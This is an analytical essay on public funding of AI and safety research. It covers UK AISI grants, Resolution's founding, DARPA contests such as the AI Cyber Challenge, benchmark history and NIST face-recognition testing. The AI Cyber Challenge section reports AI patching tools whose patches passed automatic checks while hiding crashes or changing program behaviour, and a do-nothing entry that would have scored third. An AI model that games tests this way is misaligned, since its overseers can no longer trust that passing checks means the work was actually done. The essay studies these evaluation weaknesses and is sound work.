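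Evidence from health research suggests that funders can change project descriptions more easily than the research itself. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) used software to sort 26,510 European and American health projects into five levels, from basic biomedical research to health policy. In the EU's collaborative programme, which defines the topics of its calls for proposals, project descriptions shifted markedly over time towards diagnosis, population health and health systems. Descriptions changed less in programmes where scientists chose their own topics. But papers from the collaborative projects shifted less than the descriptions did, and basic biomedical research remained central.

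The gap may have an innocent explanation, since a project about screening patients may still need laboratory work, which may also be easier to publish. The gap could also have arisen because some applicants wrote their proposals to fit the call and then carried on as before. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues used software to classify text, and this method could not show which of these had happened.

AISI's selection criteria did little to stop researchers from relabelling projects they already had under way. A proposal counted as innovative if it went beyond existing work in the field, so a researcher could meet that criterion by continuing a novel project of their own. None of the five criteria covered what the applicant would do without the grant.

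During the month with an applicant, a sponsor who knows the alignment literature may turn a vague connection to safety into a real experiment, as perhaps happened at Stanford. But a sponsor may also only teach the applicant to describe the connection better. The panel was independent of the sponsors, but it read proposals the sponsors had helped write.

Measuring how much the funding changed would require comparing funded applicants with unfunded ones. Judging by the three examples, AISI was more successful at getting established researchers to work on a new problem than at getting them to learn a new field. That may be the better outcome, because an economist who applies good economics to an AI problem would be more useful than one who became a mediocre machine-learning researcher.

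### After the first round

When UK AISI announced the awards, it promised to open applications for the next round in the summer of 2026. By August, it was saying on its website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

By then, several of the people behind the programme had left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, had founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Their co-founders came from Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how AI models develop. More of AISI's alignment researchers joined them. Resolution was called Sequent for its first two weeks, until its founders discovered a startup with the same name (Resolution, *We're changing our name*).

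Resolution soon had far more money than the programme its founders had left. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety. The full sum is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is spread across 60 projects.

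An optimist would say that AISI's agenda started a field. The government paid for a list of neglected questions, over 800 teams applied to work on them, and a private funder then backed some of the list's authors on a larger scale. Resolution wants to work on much of the same subject matter, including learning theory and game theory. One question on AISI's list concerns *debate*, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess their claims. Game theory might show that debate is safe once both sides play their best strategies, but that result would be useless if training never reached that point in practice. Resolution's founders also named earlier collaboration between AISI's alignment team and Timaeus as one of the main reasons they joined forces.

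A pessimist would say that the state could not sustain what it had started. AISI ran one round, lost the programme's leaders and did not hold the second round on schedule. It also could not match the resources available elsewhere. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders set out to raise $100–150 million at first and possibly ten times more later. AISI's entire annual budget is £66 million (about $88 million).

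But Irving and the other founders did not blame the government. They said they had not joined an AI company because they wanted to be free to speak loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment, and to avoid being drawn into the same experimental work as everyone else. They also argued that a large organisation could better afford the security that companies may require before sharing their most advanced models. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, Irving praised AISI and argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave to join governments. The founders may therefore have left more because of what private money could offer than because of any failing at AISI.

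The evidence so far favors the pessimist. The missing grant round is established, but the grants are too recent to show whether they have created a lasting field, and nobody knows how many recipients will stay with alignment when the money runs out. "Could not sustain" may be too strong, since AISI still expects to fund academics. But the government now has less say over which of these questions researchers answer first. Resolution's research directors, who will initially depend on a single funder, increasingly make that decision.

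The change also affects newcomers. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than train people who need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers and worsen a shortage of experienced people elsewhere. The base grant includes a small budget for funding others, but this does not replace an open call that drew applicants from 42 countries. Researchers in other fields, such as economics, who became interested in alignment in 2026 had lost an obvious place to apply.

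### Grants, contracts and in-house teams

A public body can also pay for research through contracts or do the work itself. The choice affects how fast the work starts, how much control the body has and how many fields it can reach.

AISI had already tried smaller grants through its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 for research on subjects such as cyber attacks and the misuse of AI (UK AISI, *Grants*).

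| | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could apply | Universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
| Time with an AISI sponsor | About 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Planned time to a decision | Up to 8–10 weeks from application | 8–10 weeks from the deadline |

Both timetables are quick for academic funding, which often takes most of a year. The smaller grants were not meant to be faster, even though the largest was a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. Reviewing a £100,000 idea apparently takes about as long as reviewing a £1 million one, so a fund that makes many small grants uses more staff time per pound.

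Unlike the Alignment Project's published criteria, the Challenge Fund's rules required applicants to propose research that would not happen without the funding. This requirement addresses the right problem, but every applicant has a reason to claim that their research meets it. AISI could check the claim by comparing the proposal with the applicant's recent papers, much as Myers did. A near-perfect match would suggest that the research might have happened anyway, though the claim could still be true if the applicant had no other funding.

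Grants usually leave researchers fairly free once they have the money, but AISI controls its funding more tightly. In both schemes it pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money, but a small nonprofit has to cover salaries itself until it is paid. Paying by milestone also suits work that proceeds in predictable steps. A mathematician, who may spend a year on a proof that fails, will be tempted to promise milestones that are easy to meet.

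A contract gives an agency even more control, because the agency specifies a product and pays for its delivery. This works well for buying tests that officials can already describe, but poorly for finding out which tests are missing. Officials could specify a chemistry test like DualChem, including its format and topics, but they would have had to think of Bergemann and Morris's memory design before they could specify it.

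An in-house team can change direction fastest, because a manager can move staff to a new problem within days. People who joined a safety institute presumably don't need extra pay to work on safety, and they can work on matters that officials cannot share with a university. Irving told Reed that AISI had offered closeness to national security, policy and other governments, which companies could not provide in the same way. However, in-house teams cover fewer fields. Even AISI, which has recruited over 100 technical staff, could hardly match the range of the 466 institutions that applied to the Alignment Project.

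Grant programmes still need such a team. Someone at AISI had to write questions that a cryptographer would find interesting, coach the shortlisted applicants and recognise a good result in the final reports. Few people can do that across several disciplines, and a well-funded nonprofit can easily recruit those who can. The 60 projects can continue after their sponsors leave, but AISI will need equally capable replacements to write the next list of questions.

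## Running a challenge when success can be scored

Grants, contracts and in-house teams require a funder to choose the researchers before seeing any results. In a prize contest, the funder announces a task and pays whoever does it best. This suits a research question when success is easy to check, hard to fake and close to what the funder wants.

Few questions in AI safety meet all three conditions. A proof of a precisely stated theorem is easy to check and very hard to fake, but the theorem may have little to do with how real AI systems behave. UK AISI's question about whether people who take advice from AI end up better off is close to what officials want to know, but answering it takes months and many volunteers. The conditions also matter for NIST's cryptography competitions and for the common task method, in which many teams work on shared data and are ranked by one agreed score.

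DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles met the conditions fairly well, and its contest for automated software repair partly met them. Its programme on explainable AI had no agreed way to score results, so DARPA funded that research without holding a contest.

### Driverless vehicles, 2004 to 2007

Congress wanted one-third of the US armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. In 2003 DARPA decided to pursue this goal using its power to award prizes (DARPA, 2006). It asked for vehicles that could cross a desert course in under ten hours with no human control.

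In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. The best covered 7.5 miles of the 142-mile course, according to DARPA (2014). DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 132-mile course in Nevada and five finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the second-place car.

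The third contest, the Urban Challenge of 2007, took place on mock city streets at a former air force base. DARPA cut 89 applicants to 35 for the qualifying rounds, and 11 teams reached the final. Their cars had to merge, park and cross junctions among moving traffic, and judges scored them on time and how well they followed California's driving rules. Six cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won $2 million.

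A finish line makes success easy to check, but the race was expensive to stage. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event, nearly four times the prize, and needed more than 200 staff in the final two weeks. To prevent rehearsal, DARPA closed the area around the route to teams about ten weeks beforehand and revealed the route to each team two hours before its start.

DARPA chose the 2005 course to resemble military supply runs. The Urban Challenge resembled ordinary city driving less than its name suggests. DARPA supplied closely spaced waypoints along the route and teams had precise satellite positioning, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). *Autonomous Driving* (2014) notes that the contest also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

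*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* traces today's commercial self-driving industry to the success of the Urban Challenge. A journalist quoted in the Marron Institute's *The Brilliance within DARPA* wrote that the teams made more progress in one year than DARPA's contractors had in twenty. The best evidence of the races' influence is what their participants did next. Sebastian Thrun, who had helped lead the Stanford team, led Google's self-driving project when it started in 2009, and his first hires were all Urban Challenge alumni, according to New Equipment Digest. That project became Waymo, which runs driverless fleets in five US cities, according to R&D World. Shift Magazine (2019) also found contest entrants among the founders of Aurora and Cruise.

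These careers don't show what would have happened without the races. A student who builds a robot car for fun might have gone into the industry anyway, and a list of successful founders leaves out the entrants who went into something else. Deep learning and faster chips also arrived in the following years, making practical self-driving look more achievable. DARPA conceded in 2014 that the effects were hard to quantify.

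Still, the teams went from a best run of 7.5 miles to five finishers in 19 months, and they probably would not have moved as fast without a set date and many rivals. The military benefit is less clear. In 2014, a year before Congress's deadline, DARPA was still describing efforts to improve and deploy unmanned ground vehicles.

### Planting flaws in real software

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with a US health research agency, asked for AI systems that find security flaws in software and fix them without human help. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so counting the flaws a system finds can't show how many it missed. The organisers therefore planted flaws of their own.

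The organizers started with 24 open-source projects (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). They wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on past programming mistakes. They didn't reuse the old flaws unchanged because an AI model's training data might have included descriptions of them. The final had 48 scored tasks and 63 planted flaws. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change to it. Eight of the tasks about recent changes contained no planted flaws and served only as a chance to find real ones.

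To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, which the organisers could confirm by running the program. Patches were harder to judge. According to the contest's scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), a patch had to stop the crashes from every known input for that flaw, and the program still had to pass its ordinary tests. The known inputs included those from rival teams, which was clever because a narrow patch that blocks one crash may well fail on an input that another team found.

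The organisers also banned unrealistic patches, such as fixing one memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, and acknowledged that loopholes might remain. DARPA had reason to worry about loopholes. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), one competitor in its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) afterwards simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third.

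### How the weights choose the winner

A system could earn up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, up to 6 for a working patch, and up to 1 for a correct verdict on a warning from another tool. It could also gain or lose up to 7 by linking its findings about the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that the points reflected how much developer time each kind of result would save or waste.

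Two multipliers then adjusted these points. The speed multiplier was 0.5 + (time left ÷ twice the total time), so it fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions on that task that were accurate. Because of the fourth power, a team with 90 per cent accuracy would lose almost none of its points, and a team with 50 per cent accuracy would lose only about 6 per cent.

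Suppose two teams, Hasty and Careful, each fix eight flaws in one task, each earning 48 points before any adjustment. Hasty submits its patches at the start, along with eight others that fix nothing. Careful spends half the available time checking, then submits only the eight patches that work. The table covers only patches.

| Scoring rule | Hasty | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| The contest's rule | 48 × 1 × 0.9375 = 45 | 48 × 0.75 × 1 = 36 |
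| Same accuracy rule, no reward for speed | 48 × 0.9375 = 45 | 48 × 1 = 48 |
| Same speed rule, points multiplied by r | 48 × 1 × 0.5 = 24 | 48 × 0.75 × 1 = 36 |

The teams do the same work in every row, but Hasty wins only under the contest's rule. Hasty could submit 19 useless patches along with its eight good ones and still win by a fraction of a point. A funder that removed the reward for speed, or penalized false alarms more heavily, would encourage teams to check their work before submitting it.

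The right scoring rule depends on who will use the tool. A hospital under attack may want eight fixes now, even if some are bad. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project may stop reading after the third useless patch. No experiment can settle how to weigh these users against each other, so the organisers made a policy choice when they wrote the formula.

The accuracy rule decided second place in the final. Before penalties, the security company Theori had about 227 points and its rival Trail of Bits had 220. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), says that 44 per cent of Theori's submissions were accurate, compared with 89 per cent for Trail of Bits. Theori lost 16.3 points and dropped to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Zhang and colleagues found that most of its invalid submissions came in bursts on a few tasks, so the penalty may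 reflect a risky strategy more than poor technology.

### What the results measured

The seven finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent, though on different tasks. DARPA also reported 18 real flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later worked from the full competition records and counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of which the teams had patched.

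The real flaws are fewer than the planted ones but matter more for the contest's validity, because a planted flaw might be artificial in a way that makes it easier to find.

DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152 and compared it with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison is too favourable to the contest, because the organisers' slides, published as AIxCC's main stage presentation, show that a "task" meant any successful proof, patch, verdict or link. The slides also put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. At $152 each, that would be about 2,360 successes, so the figure must count the same flaws many times over.

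Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 25 real flaws gives about $4,500 per flaw. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, and one team working alone would have spent less, since all seven teams searched the same code. But the figure excludes the cost of developing the systems.

The ranking is also poor evidence about which team had the best methods. Georgia Tech and its partners, competing as Team Atlanta, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits's 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to system stability. Trail of Bits's and Theori's systems both stalled partway through the six-day final, probably because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory early and never recovered.

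Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the tasks were by running fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A simple AI patching tool, given proof of each flaw, fixed 31. They concluded that a system that applied such ordinary techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and the finding makes their own victory look less impressive.

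Whether this is a fault depends on what DARPA wanted. A hospital cannot use a tool that crashes, so a contest that rewards reliability largely serves the practical goal. Such a contest is much less useful for finding out which research ideas work, and the organisers' records were not detailed enough to distinguish weak methods from broken software afterwards.

Automatic scoring has a more serious limit when it is applied to patches. In the same laboratory tests, two AI patching tools produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts rejected 46 of them. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One gave images the wrong colours at the edges. The tools used 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check the patches. Expert review took about a week of one person's time for each tool, and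 the contest also needed manual assessment of patches. Finding flaws is therefore a nearly ideal contest task, but automatic checks can only partly establish whether a fix is correct.

### The tools in 2026

DARPA (2024) announced at the semifinal stage that finalists would have to agree to release their systems to accept prizes. DARPA then added $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000.

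This gives better evidence than the final did that the contest measured something useful, because nobody had prepared the code for the teams. But it is not a controlled comparison, because the teams chose their projects and had improved their systems after the contest.

Some of the changes show where the contest had differed from real work. The systems now had to accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read, whereas before they had only fed data to a scoring program. Zhang and colleagues note that the contest systems ran on large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a small developer needs something that runs cheaply on one machine.

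The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation group, has tried to make the tools easier to adopt. It now hosts OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of Team Atlanta's work. OpenSSF says Team Atlanta has used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects.

Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to take an interest. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the systems would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success through a partnership with the US health department, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

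Commercial AI has also improved quickly, and by 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws too. This makes it harder to say how much the contest changed. The finalists argue that their tools are far cheaper to run, though they have an interest in saying so. But an open-source tool that a hospital supplier can afford may be worth having even if a private company would have reached the same ability a year later.

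### A question without a score

DARPA's Explainable AI programme studied how an AI system could explain its decisions to the people who use it. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021.

Early in the research, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions a user might have about such a system, including why it made a decision, why it didn't make a different one, when to trust it and how to correct an error. An explanation that answers one of these questions well can be useless for another. For example, a bank clerk may learn that an AI system rejected a loan because of the applicant's income, but still not know whether the system is reliable for self-employed applicants.

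*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, says DARPA wanted systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust is difficult to score because users should trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. If a survey only asked how much they trust it, a persuasive explanation of a bad decision would score well.

Researchers used user studies in place of the missing score. A researcher can ask volunteers whether an explanation satisfied them, test whether they can predict what the system will do next, or measure how well they perform a task with its help. These measures can disagree. In an invented example, a system gives the right yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time. One explanation is so convincing that users accept every answer, so they are also right 80 per cent of the time. Another makes users suspicious,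 so they catch half of the system's errors but also reject 5 per cent of its correct answers, which leaves them right 86 per cent of the time. The second explanation is more useful, but users may well prefer the first because it is less work.

A prize for the most satisfying explanation would have pushed teams towards the first kind. A prize for task performance would have been better, but the result would have depended on the task and the volunteers, and every new version would have needed another study. By contrast, running a program to see whether it crashes takes seconds and needs no volunteers.

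DARPA paid some researchers to build explainable models and others, in a separate strand of the programme, to study the psychology of explanation and work out what a good explanation is. This was sensible, because a contest would have required DARPA to choose a definition at the start, and teams would have spent four years optimising for it. The programme ended without a winner, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed what had succeeded, what had failed and what they had learned in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

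A safety institute that wants to measure deception or manipulation is in much the same position as DARPA in 2016. It would do better to fund work on competing definitions first, and hold a contest only if researchers agree on one.

### Objections to contests

Critics object that teams build for the contest, as the finalists did when they rewrote their software. This is harmless if the contest closely resembles the real task, since the funder then wants teams to build for it. DARPA's hidden desert route worked because a team could prepare only by building a vehicle that coped with unfamiliar desert. Changing the task between rounds also helps, as when DARPA moved from open desert to streets with traffic. The objection is much stronger when the score leaves out something important, like pedestrians, because a team that works on the missing part will probably lose to one that doesn't.

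A second complaint is that the losers' effort goes to waste. In DARPA's 2005 challenge, 195 teams applied and one won money. The 43 teams that reached the qualifying event had more than 1,000 members. If each member gave three months' work, DARPA would have got about 250 years of labour for its $2 million prize, or $8,000 per year of work, which was a good deal for DARPA but not for most entrants.

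Some of the losing teams' work survived. DARPA published every team's technical paper in 2005. Team DAD stopped after 26 miles, but it had built a rotating laser sensor that DARPA singled out in its report to Congress. Kyle Vogt, who later co-founded Cruise, entered the 2004 race that nobody finished. These are selected successes, and most entrants presumably gained little beyond experience.

A funder can reduce the waste by paying teams in advance, which also lets in teams without rich sponsors. Some Urban Challenge teams received up to $1 million for development, according to *Caroline* (2014), an account by a German team that entered without this funding. Each AI Cyber Challenge finalist received $2 million before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025). But the funder then has to choose promising teams early and pay for some failures, both of which a prize was supposed to avoid.

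The hardest objection to answer is that funding ends when the prizes are awarded. Driverless car development survived this because Google had money and wanted the technology. The AI Cyber Challenge had less eager customers, and DARPA's extra $1.4 million was small compared with the $29.5 million it had set aside for prizes. Software also needs maintenance long after a contest ends, and the prizes don't reward that work.

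Contests on AI safety may have even fewer customers for the winning methods. A company has a commercial reason to buy a self-driving car, but much less reason to buy a test that could delay its next product. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future contests plan deployment with open-source developers from the start. A safety institute could similarly find a regulator or buyer who will use the winning method, and set aside part of the prize money to maintain it.

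## Setting a shared test and watching what it does to the field

A government can set a test and repeat it for decades, unlike a prize contest, which ends when the funder pays the winner. Researchers can then organise their work around the test. DARPA began setting such tests for speech recognition in the 1980s, and NIST administered them. This became known as the common task method, and most of AI research later adopted some version of it.

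### Why DARPA wanted a score

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA funded AI research before then. From the 1960s, it gave a few leading laboratories two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often couldn't judge the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. A history that DARPA commissioned describes managers watching speakers for nervousness and sweating to guess whose project was in trouble.

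Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a respected executive at Bell Labs, said it appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one attempt in the early 1970s, funders gave the field little money until the mid-1980s. Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, then proposed a competition that would let the agency see at once what it was getting for its money. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the most accurate would win the grant.

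The linguist Mark Liberman described the method in a talk, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). Officials first worked with researchers to define the task in detail, then published the definition. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Every team received the same training data and some practice test data, while NIST kept the real test data for periodic public rounds of testing. When the results came out, the teams had to explain their methods to DARPA and to each other.

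The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "I did not take the pills" and a speech recognition system drops "not", it has made one error in six words, an error rate of 17 per cent. A system that transcribes "the pills" as "them pills" has the same error rate, although only the first mistake could hurt anyone. Researchers knew the measure was crude, but it settled a years-long debate over whether statistical methods worked better than hand-written rules. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

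Liberman thinks the method worked partly because funders could see progress and so kept paying. It also changed researchers' daily work. Some had complained that being tested twice a year was like going back to first grade, but with free scoring software they were soon testing themselves every hour. Sharing data and methods became so useful that many groups took part without any DARPA money. A good shared test can therefore help a body with a small grant budget attract researchers it could never afford to hire.

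### What happened to the error rate

DARPA made the task harder in stages. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists these as small-vocabulary commands, newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and then telephone conversations. Progress within a stage could be fast. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2 per cent to 13.5 per cent in a year.

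The longest record comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers who were given a topic to discuss. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) provides the figures up to 2015. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon and colleagues, 2017) provides the 2017 figure, which is also IBM's. The last figure is the best published result according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

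| Year | Word error rate | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | – |
| 2000 | 19.3% | 15% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 6% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 6% |
| 2017 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 2022 | 4.3% | 5% |

The early figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because the standard test recordings date from 2000. Liberman says that error rates under the common task method generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor. Error rates on Switchboard fell much less regularly. Saon and colleagues mention that rates were still about 14 per cent a few years before 2017, so between 2004 and 2015 they must have barely changed for a long time and then fallen sharply as neural networks arrived. A funder who judged the test by the progress made in, say, 2009 might have cancelled it.

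Nobody ran a comparison speech programme without a shared test, so the record can't show how much of the improvement the test caused. In 2020, Liberman and Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who organised the first contest, published an article in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A summary of the article also credits long-term funding, larger datasets and faster computers.

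The Switchboard score became harder to interpret as it fell. Researchers had long cited 4 per cent as the human error rate, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no known source. They included the test recordings in the normal workload of professional transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.9 per cent. Microsoft's system scored 5.8 per cent, and the company announced that it had reached human parity. A few months later Saon and colleagues reported 5.5 per cent for IBM's system and said this was still worse than the human performance they had measured.

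The 4.3 per cent result has a different problem. Its developers acknowledged that most of the speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, and that they had tuned the system's settings on the test itself. After two decades of use, the recordings no longer served as unseen test data.

The choice of callers also affects the results. On calls between friends and relatives, the professional transcribers' error rate nearly doubled, to 11.3 per cent, and Microsoft's system did about the same. The gap between accents is more persistent. Speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 worked reliably for mainstream American English but did worse on minority accents. That gap did not reliably shrink over the period, and some new versions handled minority accents much worse than earlier ones had.

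### One way of working

Koch and Peterson argue that the common task method made AI research both fast and narrow. Most sciences judge new work slowly and by several standards, such as accuracy, simplicity, efficiency and whether anyone can explain the result. DARPA replaced most of this with predictive accuracy on tasks it chose. Researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence was, and they could not easily ignore a newcomer with a good score. But a researcher whose career depends on beating the best score has good reason to start from the current best method and change it slightly. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows only one very productive crop. The crop here is deep learning, the training of ever-larger neural networks on ever more data.

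Their evidence includes 45 interviews, some with the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches to AI, to estimate how often researchers published on each. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Publications on the other approaches stayed roughly level, which means that researchers did not abandon them. But the whole field was growing fast, so the older approaches' share of publications shrank, mainly because they attracted fewer newcomers than deep learning did.

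The timing complicates the argument, because DARPA's first contest was in 1987 and several families of methods competed under the same kind of scoring for the next 25 years. Koch and Peterson accept this. In their account, peer review and mathematical theory still made researchers care about other qualities, and no method could yet win simply by getting bigger. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the plot with a table of accuracies. The field narrowed once graphics chips and huge datasets made scale a dependable way to raise the score and a few companies could afford far more of it than anyone else. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning then made the older kinds of judgement harder to apply, because nobody could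 see inside the models well enough to assess them by anything other than their scores.

By then DARPA and NIST had lost much of their influence over the tasks. The US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters." The officials had persuaded the field to organise itself around tests, and whoever had the most data and computing could then write the most influential tests.

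The best reply is that researchers converged on deep learning because it was better, and that only a public test could have convinced them. Neural networks had been unfashionable for years. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the community might have taken many more years to accept them, if it ever had. Critics who worry about conformity would expect a shared score to favor the established idea, but here it helped an unpopular one win, as it had with statistical speech recognition in 1987.

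Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives evidence that the winners deserved to win. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

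*Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should reward ideas more than scores, agrees with Koch and Peterson. It cites research in which the winner often depended more on the choice of test set than on the methods, and in which random variation between training runs was much larger than the reported gains. These findings may be compatible with Hardt's, because a big improvement in design can carry over to other data even if a lead of half a percentage point doesn't, and much of a typical leaderboard consists of small leads. Hardt also limits his claim to the ImageNet era. Developers now train language models on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more of the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change how the top models rank.

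Neither side can show what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that whether a monoculture produces better or worse knowledge can't be answered. Their argument seems strongest for qualities that accuracy doesn't measure. Even a ranking that holds perfectly on new data ranks systems only by accuracy, and better scores gave nobody a reason to make the systems easier to explain. DARPA later had to fund that work separately through its Explainable AI programme.

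The history suggests that a safety institute probably does little harm by setting a single score as long as several methods can compete for it. The risk grows when one method can raise its score with computing power alone, because researchers who have enough of it will then have little reason to try anything else.

### Adding a second measure: face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests show what can happen when an examiner changes what it reports. For years, companies had submitted algorithms to NIST, which ranked them by accuracy. In December 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported errors separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST says it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images.

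A face recognition system makes a *false negative* error when it fails to match two photos of the same person, and a *false positive* error when it matches photos of two different people. According to the extracts published by Explore AI Ethics (2019), false negative rates often differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. An overall accuracy figure did not show these differences between groups. On the better-quality photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

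Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had already shown that such systems could be unfair. In 2018 they found that commercial programs misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. But their study covered a different task from NIST's and only a few products. NIST already had millions of photos and algorithms from nearly the whole industry, so it could show how common the problem was and which developers had largely avoided it. NIST reported that, in searches of a large database, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. This made it hard for a vendor to argue that fairness would reduce accuracy too much.

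The Security Industry Association objected to the emphasis on ratios. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but still in only 0.1 per cent of comparisons. It adds that NIST tests whatever developers submit, including early versions that may never go on sale.

Whether 0.1 per cent is small depends on the use. A phone that compares its owner's face with one stored photo will seldom go wrong at that rate. But if the police compare a suspect with 10,000 photos, and each comparison is independent, they should expect about ten false matches if the people in the photos face a 0.1 per cent rate, and one if they face 0.01 per cent. Real search systems use stricter settings, but a rate that is low for a single comparison can still produce false matches in a large search.

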